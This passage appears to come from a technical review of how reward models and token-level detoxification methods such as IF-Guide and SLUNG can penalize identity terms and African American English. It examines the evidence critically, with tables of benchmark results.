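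Word frequency also affects the scores. In eight of the ten models, more common words scored higher as the "greatest thing". After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant in five. Rarer identity terms could therefore lose some reward because they are rare. But rare words can still score high. The small Gemma-based model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The researchers did not report a separate frequency test for identity terms.

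### Biases inherited from pretraining

A reward model may also acquire its biases before it is trained on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The differences were medium-sized, and the word probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same pattern.

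They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It closed only after training on roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, but at that point a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama-based one.

The follow-up did not test identity terms, but it found that a large gap remained between two reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suspect that this method helps preserve old biases. The two small models that gave "homosexuals" and "blacks" such low scores belong to the same family, so associations from web text may have contributed to those scores.

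There is weak evidence against this. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also ranked tokens by the probabilities that the Gemma language models gave them as answers. Adding the "best" and "worst" results put taboo words at the bottom for reward models but not for the Gemma models, which suggests that preference training introduced the aversion. But the bottom of the Gemma lists is full of foreign word fragments and code that a language model would almost never write in reply to an English question, so a word such as "gays" could be far less likely than it should be and still rank well above them.

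A better experiment would reuse the follow-up's design and train reward models from several base models on the same preferences, once with the original data and once with identity terms balanced between preferred and rejected answers. If balancing removed the low scores, the likely cause would be how often the terms appeared in rejected answers. Pretraining would be the likely cause if the scores still varied with the base model.

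### Effects on language models trained with these rewards

These results do not show that a language model trained on the rewards would avoid the words. Christian and colleagues trained no language models in the 2025 study, and they say it is unclear how the biases would interact with the original model and the penalty for moving away from it. Reinforcement learning also compares only answers that the model writes. If the model never answers "homosexuals" to a question about the greatest thing ever, the score for that answer has no effect on training.

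The score of a bare word is also weak evidence of how heavily the word is penalized inside a sentence. If a language model is rewarded for changes in score, the penalty for "gay" after "My aunt is" depends on how much adding the word lowers the score. A reward model could give "gay" a low score as a one-word answer but not penalize it in that sentence. Reward models learn mostly from full answers, so their scores for single words may be among their least reliable.

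Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and two other older models directly on preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data, without a separate reward model. The trained models refused harmless requests at different rates across demographic groups. This is a kind of collateral suppression, but it affects which questions a model will answer rather than which words it will write.

Demir and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with a recent reward model from Skywork, the developer of three of the ten models in the 2025 study. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in race (black or white) or gender, where that difference should not affect the answer. Training made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. The language model learned to write answers that the reward model scored higher only when the prompt named a particular group.

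This is good evidence that a language model can pick up a reward model's reactions to identity. But the trained model's failures often included unrequested comments on the person's race or gender, so at least in this experiment, the reward seems to have encouraged the model to mention identity where it was irrelevant rather than to avoid the subject.

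## African American English in reward models, by text and by token

An identity term is a single word, so a researcher can look up its score. A dialect is harder to test because much of AAE consists of ordinary English words in combinations that mainstream English doesn't allow. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models' scores for whole texts in AAE and mainstream English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared both whole texts and single tokens, and the two comparisons gave different results.

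The rewards in these studies measure which answers people prefer overall, for reasons that include correctness, helpfulness, tone and safety. A low reward for AAE therefore doesn't mean that the reward model treats the dialect as toxic. The model may favor formal writing, which would fit the earlier finding that language models acting as judges rated AAE only slightly more toxic than mainstream English but much lower on professional tone. Reinforcement learning would discourage AAE in either case, but correcting the toxicity labels would remove only one of the causes.

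### Rules for translating answers into AAE

The RewardBench leaderboard tests reward models on prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Mire and colleagues removed items containing programming code, which translation would have broken, and kept 1,843. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with two sets of ten rules.

The first set, VALUE, changes grammar. It turns "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", dropping "is" and the possessive ending. Other rules add a second negative or replace "aren't" with "ain't". Three AAE speakers had checked the rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and by majority vote they accepted at least 91.4 percent of each rule's changes.

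The second set, PhonATe, changes spelling to imitate pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh" and "person" can become "pussen". Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated its translations of social media posts at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The results are often stranger on a chatbot's formal prose. "Euthanize" becomes "ufenize", and "healthy ways to manage" becomes "healthy wase to manned", which is not AAE.

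### Accuracy on the translated benchmark

A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the better answer the higher reward. Mire and colleagues measured this for 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters, first on the original texts and then on versions with the prompt and both answers in AAE. Every model did worse on AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

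Some errors made a model too permissive and others made it too cautious. For the iPhone question, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but the answer "1234" in AAE. Another model preferred the right answer to a question about how to "kill the lights" in mainstream English, but in AAE it preferred a refusal that treated the request as dangerous.

The drop in accuracy may reflect a penalty on AAE as well as a loss of judgement, even though both answers are in the same dialect, because the translation rules change long answers more than short ones. The refusal to reveal the PIN has altered words throughout its several sentences, while no rule can alter "1234". In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues list, the bad answer was short and the translation changed it little or not at all. A reward model that simply gave altered text lower scores would make these errors even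 if the dialect didn't impair its judgement of the content. Eight selected examples can't show how much of the drop this explains, but comparing only answers of similar length would help.

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are trained on too little AAE. For the 13 models with public preference data, a dialect classifier gave the training texts an average AAE probability of 5 to 8 percent, while it gave real AAE tweets 39 percent.

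### Penalties on translated answers and on tweets

The next test compared the rewards for a text in mainstream English and its AAE counterpart. Mire and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a measure of spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On the machine-translated answers, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. The researchers also used 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets and translations that Groenwold and colleagues collected. On these, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Nine models scored the AAE text significantly higher, six scored the mainstream text higher, and two showed no clear difference.

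The odd spelling is one likely reason for the disagreement. The dialect classifier gave the translated answers an average AAE probability of 10 percent, compared with 39 percent for the tweets. If the reward models were reacting to AAE itself, they should penalize the tweets more. This argument isn't conclusive, because the classifier learned from tweets and may miss AAE grammar in a chatbot's prose.

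The tweets are a poor test in other ways. They have no prompts, so the reward models had to score each one as an answer to an empty prompt. Five of the 17 models are language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Their "reward" is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability after that training and its probability before. This is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the length of the text, and Groenwold's translators had to spell out abbreviations, which can make a translation longer than the original tweet. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO models. For the other 12 models, d ranged only from −0.26 to 0.33.

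*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which synthetic AAE understated the effects of the real dialect. Here the synthetic text produced the larger effect, so auditors can't assume that artificial translations will give a conservative estimate.

Two controls would help separate the effect of dialect from that of spelling. Researchers could score the answers after applying the grammar rules but before applying the spelling rules, and they could score mainstream answers with the same number of random misspellings added. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang ran these controls on reward models. Without them, the large penalties are good evidence that reward models give lower scores to these particular translations, but weaker evidence that they penalize AAE.

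### Mainstream answers to questions in AAE

Mire and colleagues also tested whether rewards would steer a conversation in AAE toward mainstream English. For questions in AAE, they compared the rewards for an answer in AAE and the same answer in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream answers higher, with d between 0.34 and 0.85. The models also scored the mainstream answers higher when the questions were in mainstream English, with d between 0.39 and 0.96.

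The table shows five of the 17 models. Positive numbers mean a preference for mainstream English.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy on AAE | d, translated answers | d, human-written pairs | d, answers to AAE questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | −4 points | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | −4 points | 0.87 | −0.26 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −5 points | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
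| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | −7 points | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| SOLAR-10.7B (DPO) | −5 points | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.47 |

In 13 of the 17 models, the preference for answers in mainstream English was slightly weaker when the question was in AAE, but it did not come close to reversing in any model.

This test is the most relevant to training because reinforcement learning also compares different answers to the same question. Training on these rewards would push a language model toward answering AAE speakers in mainstream English. But the test reuses the earlier translations, so the reward models may again have been reacting to words like "ufenize".

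It is also unclear how a chatbot should respond to a user who writes in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. But a person who doesn't want a chatbot to imitate them may still want help drafting a text message in their own dialect. A general penalty on AAE answers would also make the chatbot worse at drafting such messages.

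### The same answer to two versions of a question

Yang tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from three developers. The test used ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect, so it avoids the garbled machine spellings. Yang attached the same correct answer to both versions of each problem and calculated

Δr = r(mainstream question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

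A positive Δr means that the answer earned more after the mainstream question.

| Type of problem | Average Δr |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the averages except the one for mathematics differ significantly from zero, but the effects are small, with d no larger than 0.25. The sign also varies between models. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on the base version of Llama 8B and another on the instruction-tuned version. The first has an average Δr of +0.41 and the second −0.19. Yang concludes that reward models' dialect preferences are inconsistent and depend on the task and the model.

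However, only the question changed dialect while the answer stayed the same, so Δr can't show whether a reward model penalizes a language model for writing AAE.

Δr may not affect training at all, because training depends only on score differences between answers to the same question. A reward model could add 0.43 to every answer to a mainstream question and still rank them in the same order. Training a reward model on pairs of answers doesn't keep these offsets equal between dialects, so it isn't surprising that their sign changes from task to task. A harmful effect would appear in the score difference between a good and a bad answer to the AAE question, which Mire and colleagues' accuracy test measures.

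### Dialect tokens scored alone

For the token test, Yang adapted the question Christian and colleagues had used for identity terms, asking for the greatest thing ever "in one word or subword". Yang collected tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts or only in their mainstream counterparts, and had the reward models score each one as a complete answer. Tokens found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average.

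That figure combines AAE with Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. It also combines reward models with very different scales: the standard deviation of the scores was 0.06 in one model and 3.97 in another. For AAE alone, the raw difference was 0.50. When Yang measured it in each model's own standard deviations, it averaged 0.24, a small effect. Nine of the ten models scored AAE-only tokens higher, and the tenth showed almost no difference.

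The two groups of tokens also differ in more than dialect. The dialect group includes "wanna" and "lil", and the mainstream group includes "Calculate" and "regardless". "Calculate" is an instruction from a reasoning problem and makes little sense as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. "Wanna" is informal, but speakers of many dialects use it. The test may therefore partly measure a preference for casual, friendly words over dry ones. Comparing "lil" with "little" would have controlled for meaning.

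Yang reports extremely small p-values for the difference, as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵ for the combined data. These overstate the certainty because the sample can include the same token once for each of ten reward models and seven tokenizers, and those repeated scores are not independent evidence about AAE.

### Lexical and contextual bias

Yang interprets the results as evidence that dialect bias in reward models is contextual rather than lexical. A lexical bias lowers a text's score because the text contains a particular word, as when a classifier reacts to "gay". A contextual bias lowers the score because of how the words are combined, even if the model scores each word normally on its own.

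Yang's measurements alone don't establish this, because the whole-text test varied the question, the token test compared unlike words, and Mire and colleagues found their penalties on AAE answers in different reward models. The structure of AAE is a better argument. "She at the library" contains no word specific to AAE, so no single token's score can reflect a penalty on the missing "is". An auditor who checked only isolated tokens in Yang's models would conclude that most of the models slightly favor AAE, and would miss any penalty on its grammar.

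Experiments on language models support the importance of grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that multiple negation and other constructions that span a whole clause had a stronger effect than features with more distinctive words and verb forms, such as "finna" (about to) and "be" for habitual actions.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested eight AAE features separately, including "finna", "ain't" and the spelling "-in" for "-ing". Each one triggered racial stereotypes in language models, and texts with more AAE features triggered stronger ones. Because the features appeared in sentences, the experiment doesn't show that scoring words in isolation would have revealed the bias.

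The score of an isolated token also differs from a token's reward during training, which depends on context. RED, for example, rewards each token by how much it changes the score of the text so far. Suppose a reward model gives "She" 0.2, "She is" 0.3 and "She at" −0.3 (invented scores). The reward is then +0.1 for "is" and −0.5 for "at". The language model would learn to write "is" after "She", even though "at" could have an ordinary score by itself and normal rewards in other sentences. A token-level penalty can thus suppress a rule of grammar without lowering the overall frequency of any AAE word, and a search for penalized vocabulary would not detect this.

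### Overt and covert prejudice after human feedback

Tests that mention Black people can also miss a bias against AAE. Hofmann and colleagues put texts in AAE or mainstream English into prompts such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and measured how likely 12 language models were to continue with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They call this matched guise probing, after experiments in which people listen to speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. The associations it measures are covert because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt associations, they asked the models about Black people directly.

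To examine the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to GPT-3, which was not. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Associations | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (about Black people) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (about authors of AAE texts) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became significantly more favorable, while the covert ones showed no significant change. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap did widen, but because the overt stereotypes improved, not because the covert ones clearly worsened. The comparison also covers only nine prompts and one pair of models, which may differ in ways besides human feedback.

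Unlike the reward model studies, this one tested other explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with noisy text, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the stereotypes. Larger models predicted AAE text better, with lower perplexity, but showed stronger covert prejudice, so an auditor can't treat better predictions of AAE text as evidence that a model judges AAE speakers fairly.

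Later studies have found covert prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from Groenwold and colleagues' pairs on 12 traits. All three models generally gave the mainstream versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. Some of the largest differences were for articulateness and incoherence, and the punctuation the translators added may have contributed to them.

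The differences usually grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52 percent. Developers sometimes create preference data by having language models choose between two answers side by side. The result suggests that such choices could penalize AAE more than separate ratings would, though Kondapally and colleagues tested trait ratings, not preferences between answers.

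Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contrary to Hofmann's results. But the two studies mean different things by "overt". Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any AAE text, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to the AAE text itself. Both results can be true, because a model can describe Black people favorably in general and still rate a labeled AAE text poorly.

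*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to judgements about housing and found covert bias against Nigerian varieties of English as well as AAE.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested preference training most directly in *Aligning to What?*, because they trained the models they compared instead of using finished products. They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and measured covert associations with AAE before and after. None of the methods changed the overall pattern much, even when they trained for three passes over the data instead of one, or translated the data into AAE. The pattern was less uniformly negative than in Hofmann's study, since Llama 3 associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with AAE. They trained only small adapters,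 which add a limited number of parameters to the model, so full training might have had a larger effect.

In one run, Barnhart and colleagues trained a language model with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a reward model that Mire and colleagues had also tested. For questions written in AAE, the reward model clearly preferred answers in mainstream English (d = 0.58), yet training with it left the language model's covert associations mostly unchanged. Those associations concern how a model judges people who write AAE, and a model could keep them while writing less AAE itself. Barnhart and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained model wrote AAE or how well it predicted harmless AAE text, so the run can't show whether the reward model's preference caused collateral suppression.

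## Penalizing or skipping marked tokens during training

Reinforcement learning corrects a model that has already learned from toxic text. Developers can intervene earlier by marking risky tokens in the training text and changing how the model learns from them. The rest of the page stays in the training data, whereas a document filter would delete it. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a model for giving probability to marked tokens. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar penalty and a milder alternative that skips the marked tokens. Neither team tested AAE or identity terms, so the only evidence on whether these methods suppress either one comes from how the methods work and from experiments with related problems.

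### How IF-Guide marks tokens

IF-Guide estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, rather than looking for the words that seem most toxic. It does this with influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how a model would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more.

Coalson and colleagues began with prompts and continuations from RealToxicityPrompts. The Detoxify classifier sorted them into about 20,000 toxic examples, which scored above 0.75, and 64,000 non-toxic ones, which scored below 0.25. For each set, the researchers calculated the average gradient g, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make those continuations more likely. The score of a training token is then

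score = −(g_toxic − g_non-toxic)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(token)

H describes the curvature of the loss, and −H⁻¹∇loss(token) estimates how the parameters would shift if the token counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this estimate by the difference between the two gradients shows whether the shift favours toxic continuations over non-toxic ones.

The subtraction is meant to cancel out punctuation and common words such as "the", which appear in both sets. Identity terms cancel only if they appear in similar ways in both sets, and a biased classifier makes this less likely. A harmless continuation about gay people goes into neither set if Detoxify scores it at 0.5, and into the toxic set if Detoxify scores it at 0.8.

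The scores alone did not work well, so the selection has several more steps:

1. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores.
2. For each document, count the tokens above the threshold and add up their scores. Rescale both figures and rank the documents by their harmonic mean.
3. Starting with the top-ranked document, mark every token above the threshold and one token on each side of it.
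4. Stop when the marked tokens make up 2 percent of the training data.

The ranking gives harmless text some protection. An otherwise unremarkable article with a single high-scoring "gay" will probably be unaffected, because it has too few high-scoring tokens to rank near the top. An article about gay rights that uses the word thirty times is less protected.

The case for scoring tokens instead of whole documents came from a failed experiment by Coalson and colleagues. They removed the half of the training documents with the highest influence and retrained a small model, but toxicity fell by only a third and perplexity rose by 21 percent.

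### Identity terms next to an insult

IF-Guide marks up to 2 percent of tokens, and it seems to reach that limit, since raising the limit to 2.5 percent changed the results. Only 1 percent of tokens can score above the 99th percentile, so at least half of the marked tokens must be neighbours whose own scores were too low to qualify.

The method depends on these neighbours. In tests on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the probability of toxicity was 0.43 without neighbours and 0.09 with one on each side. With two on each side it rose to 0.45, probably because the method then penalized too much harmless text.

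Suppose the training data contains "Those Muslim idiots moved in", and "idiots" scores above the threshold but "Muslim" doesn't. The window extends the penalty to "Muslim" and "moved". The penalty on "moved" applies only after the insult, but the penalty on "Muslim" applies right after "Those", before the model has reached the insult. "Those Muslim families moved in" begins the same way, so training makes "Muslim" less likely there too. Adjectives come before nouns in English, so identity terms will often be in this position.

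The window would mark AAE grammar in the same way. In "I saw his ass yesterday", a high score for "ass" would also mark "his" and "yesterday". Those two words are so common elsewhere that marking them here would hardly affect the model, but an identity term appears less often and has fewer harmless uses to offset the penalty.

How often this happens is unknown, because Coalson and colleagues don't report how many of the marked tokens are identity terms. Their code is public, so it would be fairly easy to count them.

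Rathi and Radford also mark neighbouring tokens in their work on removing medical knowledge, but only if a neighbour shows some sign of medical content itself. IF-Guide could similarly mark a neighbour only if its own score is positive. This would leave "Muslim" unmarked in the example if its score were zero or below, but not if the scoring had already linked the word to toxicity.

### The penalty and its effect on other words

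Ordinary training minimizes −log p for every token. IF-Guide reverses the sign for the marked ones:

loss = −Σ(unmarked) log p(token | earlier tokens) + λ Σ(marked) log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Coalson and colleagues use λ = 1. The model computes its probabilities from logits, raw scores z that it turns into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). For a marked token k, the derivative of log p_k is 1 − p_k with respect to its own logit and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. If we treat the logits as free parameters, one training step of size η therefore changes them by

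Δz_k = −ηλ(1 − p_k)  and  Δz_i = +ηλ p_i

The marked token's logit falls, and the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same proportionality for negative rewards in reinforcement learning.

A token's logit can rise without its probability rising. The table shows how one unrealistically large step (η = 1) changes invented probabilities for the word after "My neighbour is" when "gay" is marked.

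| Next word | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 60% | +0.60 | 69.6% |
| tall | 30% | +0.30 | 25.8% |
| deaf | 5% | +0.05 | 3.3% |
| gay (marked) | 5% | −0.95 | 1.2% |

"Deaf" loses a third of its probability even though nobody marked it. Only the most likely word gains probability, because its logit rises much more than the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse when the penalized token was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that the effect comes from combining softmax with negative gradients and appears even in simple logistic regression.

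Squeezing is a particular concern for AAE. If "is" is already the model's most likely word after "She", penalizing some third word there would push more probability towards "is" and away from the AAE continuation "at". An auditor who checked only the marked words would miss this. However, IF-Guide still trains the model normally on the other 98 percent of tokens, which pulls unmarked words back towards their normal frequencies. Nobody has measured how much squeezing remains after training.

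The penalty also has no minimum, because log p_k falls without limit as p_k approaches zero. The model can therefore always lower its loss by making a marked token less likely. This may explain why, when Coalson and colleagues raised λ above 1, the models began repeating tokens indefinitely and both toxicity metrics exceeded 0.80.

### Toxicity and fluency in Pythia-1B

Coalson and colleagues trained models from scratch on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared IF-Guide with two document filters, one using C4's word list and one using Detoxify, and replaced the documents these filters deleted with clean text. They also tested DPO and RAD, which uses a reward model to steer each token during generation. The table shows the results for the one-billion-parameter model.

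| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

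IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than the filters did, but it was the only method that made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22, which is an increase in loss of 0.17 per token. The increase was 0.04 in the smallest model, which has 160 million parameters, and 0.26 in Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues attribute the greater damage in larger models to limited training data, and they expect less damage in commercial models, which train on far more data.

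As with GeDi, you can't tell from the average which words became less likely. If the whole rise of 0.17 nats fell on 2 percent of the tokens, each of those would lose 8.5 nats and become about 5,000 times less likely. Perplexity would be the same if every token became about 16 percent less likely.

Perplexity rose much less when the researchers applied IF-Guide to models that had already been through ordinary training. It rose by 0.5 percent at most, while expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9. This is probably the better way to use the method, although a model could still become much worse at predicting a few rare words with only a small rise in average perplexity.

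Marking the right tokens produced much of the benefit, even without a penalty. With λ = 0, which skips the marked tokens, Pythia-410M's probability of toxicity was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for the Detoxify filter. The full penalty lowered it to 0.09 and raised perplexity from 20.8 to 21.9. A developer worried about collateral suppression could therefore skip tokens and accept more toxicity.

### Fluency tests on text with low toxicity scores

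Both fluency tests used only text that Detoxify scored below 0.25. This is sensible because a detoxified model shouldn't be penalized for getting worse at predicting toxic text. But the cut-off also excludes harmless text that Detoxify scores too high, where collateral suppression is most likely.

The 0.25 cut-off would probably discard a much larger share of Ghimire's AAE tweets than of the mainstream ones, because the AAE tweets averaged above 0.25 on toxic-bert, a closely related classifier, and the mainstream ones averaged well below it. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study that trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same bias against AAE in all five, though newer training data might reduce the problem.

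The experiment also uses Detoxify to select the toxic examples that determine the influence scores and to score the final output. If Detoxify wrongly treats "gay" as toxic, IF-Guide is more likely to mark the word, the trained model gets a better toxicity score for avoiding it, and the fluency test leaves out many of the sentences that would reveal the damage. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have demographic biases, and say they chose ones trained on balanced data to reduce the problem.

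The evaluation used BOLD, a set of prompts designed to study demographic bias, but measured only the toxicity of the continuations. For Pythia-1B, expected maximum toxicity on BOLD fell from 0.246 to 0.094. The score would fall if the model wrote respectfully about each group, but also if it changed the subject. Checking whether the continuations still named the group in the prompt would have required no new data.

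Suitable dialect data was also available, since the tweets Ghimire used came from a public collection of millions that includes dialect estimates. Measuring each model's loss on a sample of that collection would have taken little effort.

Scoring a billion tokens for IF-Guide with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so Coalson and colleagues recommend using a much smaller model, which takes 7.5 hours. They found that the resulting marks also work for other models. Reusing the marks saves money, but one biased set could affect every model trained on the same data.

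### Keeping toxic text in view without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues call their approach SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". They want a model to recognise toxic text without producing it. A model can't learn to recognise toxic text from a corpus with all of it removed, so SLUNG leaves the marked tokens in as context. When the model predicts an unmarked word, it can use the marked words before it, and it has to make some sense of them to predict well.

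SLUNG has two versions:

- Masked: a marked token contributes nothing to the loss.
- Unlikelihood: a marked token contributes −log(1 − p), which grows as the model gives the token more probability.

The unlikelihood penalty has little effect on a marked token once the model gives it a low probability, while IF-Guide's penalty stays near full strength. This follows from extending to penalties the general formula that *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives for the gradients of such losses. IF-Guide lowers a marked token's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and unlikelihood lowers it by an amount proportional to p. For a token with a probability of 0.001, IF-Guide's penalty is at 99.9 percent of its full strength and unlikelihood's is at 0.1 percent.

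The difference matters most for a word that is marked in some places and not in others. In a given context, let a be the share of cases in which the next token is an unmarked "gay", and b the share in which it is a marked "gay". Assume that no other word is marked, that nothing earlier in the text reveals which uses are marked, and that training is perfect. The model would then give "gay" the probability

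- a / (1 − b) with masking,
- a with unlikelihood,
- (a − b) / (1 − 2b) with IF-Guide's penalty at λ = 1, or zero if b is at least as large as a.

If "gay" is really the next word 5 percent of the time, the results are as follows.

| Share of uses marked | Masked | Unlikelihood | IF-Guide's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0% |

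Masking and unlikelihood remove roughly the marked uses of a word. IF-Guide's penalty also cancels one unmarked use for each marked one, so a word disappears completely once half its uses are marked. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, about 58 percent of those containing "gay" were toxic. A method that marked the word in all the toxic comments and no others would therefore pass the halfway point. The share is probably much lower in ordinary web pages, and a real model can often use earlier words to distinguish kinds of text, so these figures illustrate how the methods differ but don't predict their effects on a real model.

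### Perplexity on harmless Reddit text

To test SLUNG, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model trained on heavily filtered text, and replaced about 5 percent of its last four billion training tokens with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and each token took its sentence's score. The researchers counted the 97 million tokens below 0.0001 as not toxic, the 34 million above 0.99 as definitely toxic, and the 81 million in between as possibly toxic.

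SLUNG detects toxicity by sentence but adjusts the loss by token, so an identity term in a flagged sentence gets the same treatment as the insult. The masked version skipped both the possibly and the definitely toxic tokens, which together were more than half of the added text. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model. Wang and colleagues explain that unlikelihood is more sensitive to false positives.

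The table shows perplexity on new text. The first model is the original OLMo, which never saw the added Reddit documents.

| Training | General text | Non-toxic Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | not reported | 18.78 |
| Only the non-toxic Reddit sentences | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| All Reddit sentences, ordinary loss | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

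Unlikelihood training worsened predictions of harmless Reddit text but not of general text. This is direct evidence that a token-level penalty can also suppress harmless text that resembles the penalized text. The effect was modest, with loss about 0.03 per token higher than after ordinary training on the same documents, and the model still predicted Reddit text better than the original OLMo did. But Reddit is a much broader category than AAE or text about Muslims, so the average could easily hide a larger effect on a small group.

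The masked version showed no such damage. Both versions wrote less toxic text than a model trained the ordinary way, and in a test, their internal representations separated toxic from non-toxic comments better. When Wang and colleagues added more toxic text, in shorter training runs with up to 320 million Reddit tokens, the masked version scaled better than the unlikelihood version. On this evidence, masking is the safer choice.

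Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that a model learns from each token in two ways, by predicting it and by using it to predict what follows. Masking stops only the first. When they replaced randomly chosen tokens with plausible wrong ones, removing the loss on the wrong tokens did not reduce the damage, but flagging them in the input undid about 40 percent of it. The experiments didn't involve toxicity, but they suggest that if a method masks "Muslim" and leaves a hostile phrase after it unmarked, the model will still learn to connect the two.

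### A model that stops writing names

Wang and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the case of identity terms, although they designed it with copyrighted text in mind. They trained OLMo 1B on answers to questions about fictitious authors and marked every author's name, so that the model would learn the facts but not write the names.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
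|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied names from the question, and training with masked names nearly eliminated this. When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the model trained with masked names began its answer with "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit." No penalty was needed because, wherever a name would have gone, the model was trained only on alternatives such as pronouns.

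The researchers intended the suppression in this experiment. If a classifier wrongly marked "lesbian" or "Muslim" throughout the training data, the same process could produce a model that understands questions about these groups but avoids naming them. A standard test of knowledge or reading comprehension might not reveal this, since the masked model in the experiment still answered many questions correctly. The analogy is imperfect because the researchers marked every use of the names, while a toxicity method would leave many uses of an identity term unmarked.

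### Damage to the nearest harmless subject

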